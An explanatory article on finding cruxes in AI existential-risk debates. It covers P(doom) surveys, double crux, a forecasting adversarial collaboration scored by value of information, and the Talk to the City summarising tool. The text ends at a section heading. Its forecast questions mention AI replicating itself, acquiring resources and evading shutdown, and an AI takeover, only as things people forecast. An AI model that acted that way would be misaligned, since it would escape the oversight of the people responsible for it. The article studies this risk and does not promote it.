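# AI-assisted mapping of cruxes and disagreements in AI risk debates

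## What a crux is and what a map of a disagreement shows

Researchers disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many sum up their view in a single percentage, called P(doom). Published estimates of the chance of extinction range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks) to above 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

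Less famous researchers are divided too. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asked them in December 2024 for the chance that AI progress leads to extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a low response rate alone seems unlikely to produce a spread that wide.

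Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), but they can't sensibly be compared as they stand. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, contrasts such numbers with the work of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who ties each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. In an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%.

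People can still disagree when they share a definition. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet gave 50 Nordic researchers and experts the same definition of the event: before 2050, advanced AI causes extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the probability at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

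These people presumably differ in their reasons, which a percentage does not show. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that each P(doom) combines judgements about how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to align an AI system (get it to do what its overseers intend) and how well institutions can govern the technology. Someone who expects no powerful AI this century might say 2%, and so might someone who expects it within five years but thinks it will be easy to control. Despite giving the same number, they would have very different views about what anyone should do next.

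### Cruxes and the two tests

A crux is a claim that two parties disagree about, where settling it would change at least one party's conclusion. A point of disagreement is any claim they disagree about, whether or not it matters to their conclusions. Most long arguments contain many points of disagreement but few cruxes. Two people can look for a crux in conversation using a procedure called double crux.

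Cruxes come from premises and argument maps. A premise is a claim offered in support of a conclusion, and it is implicit if the speaker never states it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program, assuming without saying so that the skipped inputs do not matter. An argument map is a diagram or data structure that shows how claims support, attack or cause one another.

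A small invented example shows how the definition works. Vera and Tomas each estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2100. Vera says 38% and Tomas says 3%. Their conversation turns up three claims:

- Today's machine-learning techniques are enough to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work. Vera thinks so. Tomas thinks researchers will need a new approach.
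- Somebody will build such AI before 2100, by one technique or another. Both are 95% confident of this.
- People will be able to switch off or correct such an AI when it misbehaves. Vera gives this 20%, Tomas 95%.

They agree about the rest. If people lack that control, both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if people have it, at 1%. Write *a* for the probability that such AI arrives and *c* for the probability that people can control it. Each person's estimate is then

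P = *a* × [(1 − *c*) × 0.50 + *c* × 0.01].

For Vera this comes to 0.95 × (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.01), or about 38%. For Tomas it is 0.95 × (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 3%.

| Claim | Vera | Tomas | Effect of settling it | Crux? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's techniques are enough | Likely | Unlikely | Neither estimate moves | No |
| Such AI arrives before 2100 | 95% | 95% | Both estimates fall to zero if it is false | No |
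| People can control it | 20% | 95% | Both go to about 1% if it is true, about 48% if it is false | Yes |

Vera and Tomas could spend an evening discussing today's techniques and learn a good deal, but neither would change their estimate, because each expects the AI to arrive anyway. Its arrival matters enormously to both of them, but they hold the same view of it, so only the claim about control explains why one says 38% and the other 3%.

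As the example shows, a candidate crux must pass two tests. The people must disagree on it, and settling it must change a conclusion. Reber and colleagues apply much the same tests to a language model's answers, but their second test is slightly weaker, requiring only that a different answer "may have altered the conclusion".

The results of both tests depend on who is arguing and about what. If Vera were debating someone who gave powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving this century, its arrival would become a crux. If she and Tomas moved their deadline from 2100 to 2035, the dispute over today's techniques might become one too, because a new approach might not come in time. So anyone looking for cruxes has to specify the conclusion first, which people often fail to do when they talk loosely about P(doom).

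The second test is also a matter of degree. A claim can move an estimate by forty percentage points or by half a point, and a probability tree built at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, ranks claims by how far they move it. Settling a crux can also move people's estimates further apart. Suppose Tomas thought that losing control would lead to catastrophe 80% of the time, while Vera thought 50%. His overall estimate of catastrophe would still be only about 5%, because he thinks loss of control is so unlikely. If Vera accepted his 80%, her overall estimate would rise from 38% to 61%, further from his.

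Surveys usually go no further than the first test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, went further than most by asking 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their level of concern. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while academics averaged 2.93. The groups hardly differed on whether safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 2.14 and 2.29. The answers tended to fall into two clusters, which Field labels "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

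The statement about turning AIs off looks like a good candidate for a crux. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI, which Field defines as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) to come soon averaged 3.4 on the statement, and those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI averaged 1.8. But this is a correlation, and someone might have decided that the risk is small for other reasons and then agreed with whichever statements sounded reassuring. In that case, proof that the off switch fails would do little to change their mind. The sample is also limited. About one in ten of those invited replied, and only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

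### From hand-drawn diagrams to software

People drew maps of the AI risk debate by hand before language models were good enough to help. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, published a diagram of the hypotheses they thought divided alignment researchers, such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single goal-directed agent and whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Arrows marked yes, no or "defer" led from the hypotheses to the scenarios and research approaches they support. The arrows stood for soft relations of evidence, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to treat them as logical implications. They also left out several premises they considered important but uncontroversial in the field, such as that people will deploy AI where failure could be catastrophic. Leaving these out is right for a map of cruxes, though it would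 be strange in a map of the whole argument, and an outsider who rejects one of those premises will not find the objection in the diagram. When a reader questioned some of the arrows, one of the diagram's makers replied that a suggested link was too weak for its "clutter budget", and that after a few months he was no longer certain why another arrow was there.

A hand-drawn map depends on what its makers have read and remember. A language model mainly adds the ability to process far more text than a person can. The model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, drawing one according to those probabilities, and repeating, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout.

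A language model's output can vary between runs because the model samples words at random and because it may find different evidence each time. When Reber and colleagues had a model forecast events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, each run did its own web searches and did not share the results with other runs. For a set of basketball games, they removed the variation in evidence by having the model work from stored scouting reports. Maps of a disagreement built with a language model are subject to the same variation, so another run may produce a different map.

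These tools generally collect material, extract claims from it, link or score the claims, and display the result. The material may be interview transcripts, forum posts, survey answers or forecasts. A language model can generate this material as well as process it. Reber and colleagues, for example, generated about 30 forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus events to see where they diverged. Such forecasts show variation in the model's own answers rather than among experts.

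Extraction turns the material into a list of separate claims. In a simple example, Field transcribed 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to pull out the main objections, then rewrote the top nine as statements for his survey respondents to rate. Objections that Claude left out had little chance of reaching the survey.

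Reber and colleagues instead give the model two forecasts at once and ask for the factual questions on which the two disagree, so the extraction itself applies the first test. They also compare forecasts that reach the same conclusion. Two forecasts may both support a bet on oil, one predicting that world demand will grow and the other that demand will peak while supply shrinks even faster. A tool that compared only the final answers would miss this disagreement. But the method leaves out premises that every forecast shares, however much the conclusions depend on them.

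Different people phrase the same claim in different ways, so linking usually begins with merging duplicates. Reber and colleagues treat two cruxes as the same when the same evidence would confirm or refute both. Nine forecasts of one basketball game make 36 pairs, which yield around 160 candidate cruxes. Checking every candidate against every other takes about 13,000 comparisons, too many to do by hand for a single game. After merging, a tool may record which claims support or attack which others, or estimate how far each one moves a conclusion. The second test applies at this step. A tool that only groups similar statements can show what people disagree about, but it cannot separate the dispute over today's techniques from the dispute over control.

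The display may be a diagram, a tree, a ranked list or a plot of opinion groups, and a language model can write its labels and short summaries. A person or program has to decide how much detail to keep. Detail is usually lost through flattening, which reduces a position to a list of stances without the conditions, weights and links that connected them. A chart that listed Vera's view as "AI cannot be controlled" and Tomas's as "AI can be controlled" would identify their crux correctly, but it would turn her 20% and his 95% into certainties and omit their shared assumption that there will be such an AI to control.

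## How experts find cruxes by talking and forecasting together

Two people can look for a crux without software by using double crux, a well-known procedure that Duncan Sabien set out in January 2017 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes A and the other believes not-A. They look for a second claim, B, on which they also disagree. The first person would give up A on learning that B is false, and the second would give up not-A on learning that B is true. A double crux is stricter than an ordinary crux, which need only change one person's conclusion.

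CFAR's example is school uniforms. One person thinks pupils should wear them and the other doesn't. B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Pin it down. Define the terms, pick specific cases, and where possible argue about what to do instead of what to believe.
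3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then the two compare lists. They can also search together, each saying what evidence would make them drop a belief.
4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines B turning out true, then false, and notices whether their view of A would really change.
5. Repeat. If B is still too vague to settle, look for a crux of B, and carry on until there is something to look up or test.

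Finding the cruxes is the hard part, and CFAR admitted that its method was weakest there. Some people can list what their view depends on, while others soon feel that it can't be broken down. A view may also have no single crux. CFAR mentions someone with eight considerations, any five of which would be enough, and advises them to say so and carry on. Estimates of AI risk often lack a single crux, since they usually rest on several claims.

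The evidence that double crux works is mostly the experience of people who teach it. CFAR offers no trial, and in its post it asks readers for anecdotes. In *Double Crux*, a version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels the technique "Preliminary/tentative". A LessWrong commenter on *Double Crux* suspected that the crux itself might contribute little, and that the method may help mainly by giving people a goal other than winning. In the thread *How much will you bet that there aren't better strategies for resolving disagreement?*, a defender of the method appealed to personal experience and to CFAR's. A trial comparing double crux with an equally friendly conversation without cruxes could show whether the cruxes themselves help.

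### Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants

A larger exercise on AI risk grew out of a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) failed to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and asked both groups to estimate threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics replied that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments before and needed more time with them.

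The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more hours. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and later published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents commit to describing each other's views fairly and agreeing in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

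The sceptical group had eleven members, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is. The sceptics were still worried, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

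Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The definition was narrow: either humanity goes extinct, or for at least a million years world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A future in which AI permanently rules over billions of people would not count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this focus was misleading because extinction seemed perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But the definition explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group.

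Participants worked for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them had a call, usually with a moderator, with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Between calls they argued on a private forum. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Staff turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

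For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe given a yes. The organisers used these and each person's overall estimate of catastrophe to calculate the probability given a no, since the overall estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two conditional probabilities. They discarded thirteen forecasts, or 2%, because the numbers were inconsistent.

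| Forecast of existential catastrophe | Sceptical, start | Sceptical, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved closer, but little of this was due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk, which was changing quickly in the weeks after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

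Scholars in other adversarial collaborations report mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating and 41% said it was complicated. Such collaborations usually end in a joint test that gives both sides new evidence, whereas the AI participants had mostly each other's arguments and will have to wait for the evidence.

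### How much an answer would move one person

The organisers needed a way to compare candidate cruxes, and chose value of information (VOI), which measures how much someone expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty. Let *p* be a person's current probability of catastrophe, *q* their probability that the answer to the question is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ their probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. Then

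VOI = H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. A 50% forecast has the maximum entropy, one bit, and a forecast of 0% or 100% has none.

Take someone who puts catastrophe at 20% and gives a crux a 30% chance of yes. A yes would take them to 40%. A no must then take them to (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70, or 11.4%. The three entropies are 0.722 bits now, 0.971 after a yes and 0.513 after a no, so

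VOI = 0.722 − 0.30 × 0.971 − 0.70 × 0.513 ≈ 0.07 bits.

A "yes" answer would leave this person less certain, because 40% is closer to an even chance than 20%. The question still has positive value, because "no" is the more likely answer and would reduce their uncertainty by more than enough to compensate.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure uncertainty in the same way but in a different unit. In one of their examples, a forecaster at 20% gives a question a 35% chance of resolving yes and would move to 28% if it did. The formula above gives 0.015 bits, while they report 0.0045. The two values differ by a factor of 3.32, which matches the difference between base-2 and base-10 logarithms. In their unit, the 0.07-bit example would score about 0.022.

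They also divide each score by the most the person could learn, which is H(*p*), the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe happens, so the unit cancels out. The example above scores about 10% of the maximum, and their example scores 2.08%. The correction matters for this debate because a forecaster at 25% has 0.81 bits of uncertainty to lose, while one at 0.1% has only about 0.011.

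A question can also score zero. In its replication data, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Eve, a participant who gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe was 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the attack was not a crux for her. CruxBench, which a later section covers, uses VOI to score cruxes that language models write.

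### How much an answer would bring two people together

VOI is calculated for one person at a time, and two people can both learn from an answer without getting closer on average. Suppose Vera, at 38%, and Tomas, at 3%, each think a question has a 50% chance of resolving yes. Vera would move to 48% on a yes and 28% on a no, and Tomas to 5% and 1%. The question has a positive VOI for both of them, but the gap between them would be 43 points after a yes and 27 after a no, an average of 35, the same as now.

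Rosenberg and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Value of Discrimination (VOD). It is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer to a question. A positive score marks a convergent crux, whose answer should narrow the disagreement, and a negative score marks a divergent crux, whose answer should widen it. If the two people assign different probabilities to a yes, the calculation combines them by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

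The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, not the gap in percentage points. It reflects how much each person's score would improve by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. The score is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. On this scale, the question on which Vera and Tomas agree would increase their disagreement by about 6%.

There is a general reason for this. A person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts they expect to hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people agree on the chance of a yes, the average future gap between their forecasts can't be smaller than the present one, and the same holds for the Kullback–Leibler measure. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely a yes is, so such disagreement is the first test for a crux. VOI doesn't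 account for it. The claim about control passes this test because Vera and Tomas differed widely on its likelihood.

### The highest-scoring questions

Each question in the table has a 2030 deadline and was among the five such questions with the highest VOI for at least one group. Three of the seven are divergent, with a negative score in the last column. The last column gives the median over all 121 pairs of one concerned and one sceptical participant, and the other numbers are group medians. Each median was calculated separately, so a row may not match any one person's answers.

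| By 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptical) | Concerned forecast (yes / no) | Sceptical forecast (yes / no) | Share of maximum VOI (concerned / sceptical) | Share of maximum VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0% | 2.11% |
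| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% | −1.95% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
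| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0% / 0.45% | 0% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 0.71% / 0.03% | −0.93% |

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this reflects simple deference. They think it more likely that participants expected people they trust to change their minds only in response to convincing evidence. That seems reasonable, but the crux is disappointing because it specifies who would be convinced without specifying what evidence would convince them.

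The question about alignment researchers also fails to bring the groups together. Of the nine sceptics who forecast it, seven would not update at all. The concerned group would become much less worried if the answer were yes, but no is more likely and would leave them more worried than they are now. The question about the intergovernmental body has the same problem on a smaller scale. The median member of each group would learn something from the answer, but the median pair would end up slightly further apart.

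The best convergent crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The organisers asked ten-minute and one-hour versions of this question, and one or the other was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was the strongest for more than seven pairs.

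The median pair on the one-hour version were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (both aliases). Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% if it came true and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake gave it a 15% chance and would barely move either way. Their disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, should fall by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap between the two estimates and report a fall of 1.2 points. Averaging the future gaps directly gives a fall of about 1.0 point. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people found in two months would leave about 95% of the median pair's disagreement in place.

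Most of that convergence would come from concerned participants, who would become slightly less worried if years went by without the finding. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but sceptics think a yes is unlikely. Some pairs would converge much more than the median pair. Flint and Riley, for example, would settle about 23% of their disagreement. A few pairs would move apart, partly because some concerned participants thought the finding would be good news, as it would show that evaluators catch dangerous abilities in time.

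Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth would average 4% or more, and another was whether the US government would require testing before deployment. Two of the six were about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Both groups thought the idea was important, so these two questions probably had no value because of how they were worded.

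The rankings are tentative because the groups were small and many questions were statistically indistinguishable. Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. After thinking for ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise their forecast to 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below their initial forecast.

Few of these forecasts can be scored yet. Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the questions to resolve in 2030, and their report gives no outcomes, so we can't tell from it which have resolved since. A question could resolve "yes" early, but it usually can't resolve "no" until its deadline. For the METR question, "no" is the answer most likely to bring the groups together, and it can't come before the end of 2030.

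### Why so little moved

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the participants' disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides and found that each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. Sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard, and concerned participants could explain why it might be hard for AI to kill everyone. The researchers' report calls this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. Moderate seems right, since they judged the match themselves and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

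Another explanation is that seven years of news can't settle a question about 2100, especially for people who start with such low estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The organisers may also have missed better questions. Participants may also interpret the same question differently. If it asks about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant may picture one defying a government, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

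The groups disagreed less when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought that robotics would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy such AI widely.

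The organisers also asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group's median was 35% for the period before 2100 and 1% for the years from 2200 onwards, while the sceptics' medians were 7.6% and 20%. So a good part of the disagreement is about when things go wrong, which a single percentage for 2100 doesn't show. The two groups still differed widely on the chance of extinction this century.

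Rosenberg and colleagues also point to differences that go beyond AI. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought such precedents were a poor guide to something so new, and preferred to start from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and get a small chance of extinction, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival.

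Double crux does not fit a disagreement like this well, because it assumes that two people who have found B will accept the same evidence about it, and here they disagree about what counts as evidence. A later study of podcast debates, which another section covers, reaches a similar diagnosis. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know what causes the difference, but suggest professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes.

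### What the exercise cost

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. If those medians are typical, the 22 participants put in about 1,200 hours in total. Staff moderated roughly 35 one-hour calls, ran the forum and drafted the questions. Outside experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency answered questions in three further sessions. The organisers paid participants for up to ten hours a week, but the median concerned participant worked about four, so money may not be the main constraint for busy specialists.

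The project produced forecasts on 37 questions, one at a time. The organisers did not ask how people would update if two surprising things happened together, and 37 questions make more than 600 pairs. They also could not easily repeat the exercise whenever a new model changed the debate, or ask every researcher whose view might matter. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the project, also co-wrote *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues), which uses AI in an adversarial collaboration on a different subject. A language model can read what experts have already written and propose thousands of candidate cruxes without taking up the experts' time.

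## How Talk to the City finds the claims that divide speakers

Talk to the City is an open-source program that uses a language model to summarise what large groups of people think. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, began designing it in February 2023 for unions, government agencies and other organisations that want to ask open-ended questions but can't afford a team of analysts to read the answers. In an early post about its plans, the institute listed finding a group's key disagreements as one use of language models it wanted to research. The tool now has an experimental extension for finding cruxes, which its developers tried on essays about AI by people with very different views of the risk.

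### From a comment to a report

A user uploads a spreadsheet of comments, which may be survey answers, interview transcripts or posts from social media. Suppose someone answers a survey on AI policy with "I'd back a pause if China joined in, but I'd rather the companies hired more safety people." The tool handles this comment in four steps:

1. Find the topics. The model reads the comments and proposes a tree of topics and subtopics, such as "International policy" with "Pausing development" beneath it.
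2. Extract the claims. The model turns each comment into short claims, files each one under a subtopic and attaches the exact words it came from. This comment might yield "A pause would be worthwhile if China joined" and "AI companies should hire more safety staff".
3. Merge duplicates. If forty people want more safety staff, the model combines their claims into one.
4. Build the report. A web page shows the topics, the claims and the quotes behind them, with the most common ones first.

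An earlier version extracted the claims before grouping them. Users can edit the separate prompts for topic-finding, extraction and merging, according to GainForest's copy of the code, *deepgov-ndi-tttc*. A report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to generate. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) puts the usual cost at less than $10 for about a hundred paragraph-long answers.

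The second step loses some of the relationships between claims. The respondent preferred hiring to a pause, but the two claims now sit under different subtopics and nothing in the tree records the preference. A reader who clicks through to the source may still find it if the quote is long enough. The developers' *tttc-turbo documentation* aptly calls the claims "atomic", since each one has to make sense on its own.

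The AI Objectives Institute checked the accuracy of one early report, which drew on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. The interviewer thought the topics were sensible. Of 529 claims, 26 (4.91%) were inaccurate, in the wrong category or bad enough to remove, and 15 (2.84%) still had to be removed after corrections. The model had also used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. Across its reports up to that point, the Institute found that up to 10% of claims repeated another claim or were under the wrong topic. These error rates are decent for an inexpensive summary, but they cover only the claims the model extracted and don't measure what it missed.

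Sorting claims by frequency helps a union learn what most of its members care about. It is less useful for finding a disagreement, because a claim that everybody makes ranks first. Rare views can also be lost before the sorting starts. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summariser might group those 200 under "community impact" or omit them.

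### Where people have used it

The best-documented project is a 2023 pilot on how to govern AI, run by Chatham House, a British policy institute, with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation, and the AI Objectives Institute. The team was one of ten funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, according to the team's *Recursive Public*. Participants used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. A language model then summarised and grouped the arguments, and Talk to the City placed similar ones near each other on a two-dimensional map, according to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024). This produced a list of priorities for AI policy. The team then repeated the process on one of those priorities to produce a set of guidelines.

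Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan describes a more modest collaboration. The project had a Taiwanese track and an international one, and the OpenAI reports used English-language data from the international track. Chatham House did most of that work and fed the data into the tool.

Taiwan's government has used Talk to the City too. In *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs credits the AI Objectives Institute with an interactive report based on the event's open data. An early Institute product page, *Talk to the City*, describes a Taiwanese report on generative AI that people could read in English or Mandarin. In a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese official says the tool can use a meeting's transcript to identify clusters of opinion, points of division and possible bridging statements, which used to take senior researchers about a month. The official does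 not compare the tool's results with the researchers'.

According to nishio's *Talk to the City*, a group of users analysed public comments on AI and copyright with the tool in May 2024. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected the comments. *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, records a recommended grant of $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project, Moral Mirror.

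Talk to the City was still being discussed in May 2026, when Weinberg named it alongside Polis as a way to turn thousands of contributions into a structured report while keeping minority views visible. In the same article, Weinberg warned that current summarisers tend to "sand down disagreements", which would be a serious fault in a tool for finding cruxes.

All of these projects collected opinions from the public or from people affected by a policy, who usually answer a question in a few sentences and give their own views. Writers on AI risk produce long arguments and spend much of their time discussing views they reject.

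### The crux extension

*Finding cruxes in T3C* (T3C is the tool's nickname) describes the extension and includes its full prompt. The post shows the dates 29 October and 6 November without a year. The year is probably 2024, because the post presents a first prototype and the Institute's process card from May 2024 already mentions suggested cruxes as an output. It could also be 2025.

The author wants to find "crucial, maximally-controversial statements" that best divide people's views, for example by determining which side of a debate someone ends up on. The extension adds three steps to the pipeline:

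1. Write a crux for each subtopic. The model receives the topic, a short description and a list of claims, each with its speaker's name in front. It has to write a new statement that would best split the speakers into two groups, list who would agree and who would disagree, and explain its reasoning.
2. Record each speaker's stance on each crux. Agreement is 0.5, disagreement is 1, and an unknown opinion is 0.
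3. Compare the cruxes in pairs. For each pair, a speaker scores 0 for taking the same stance on both, 1 for accepting one and rejecting the other, and 0.5 if either stance is unknown. The scores fill a grid called a controversy matrix, with one row and one column per crux.

The first step is ambiguous. The author describes the aim as the most even split, but the model is prompted only for the statement that would "best split" the participants, which it could interpret as the clearest split. If nine speakers firmly accept a claim and one firmly rejects it, the split is clear but very uneven.

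The prompt also has the model assign participants to "agree" or "disagree", with no list for speakers whose view is uncertain. A speaker presumably counts as unknown only if the model leaves them out of both lists. This encourages the model to guess. The speakers never saw the statement, since the model has just written it, so the model must infer each speaker's position from a few extracted claims.

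The numbers in the second step are only labels. Averaging them would be misleading, because "unknown" is not a weaker form of agreement. For example, a group of four speakers who all agree would average 0.5, and so would a group with two who disagree and two whose views are unknown.

### The test on essays about AI

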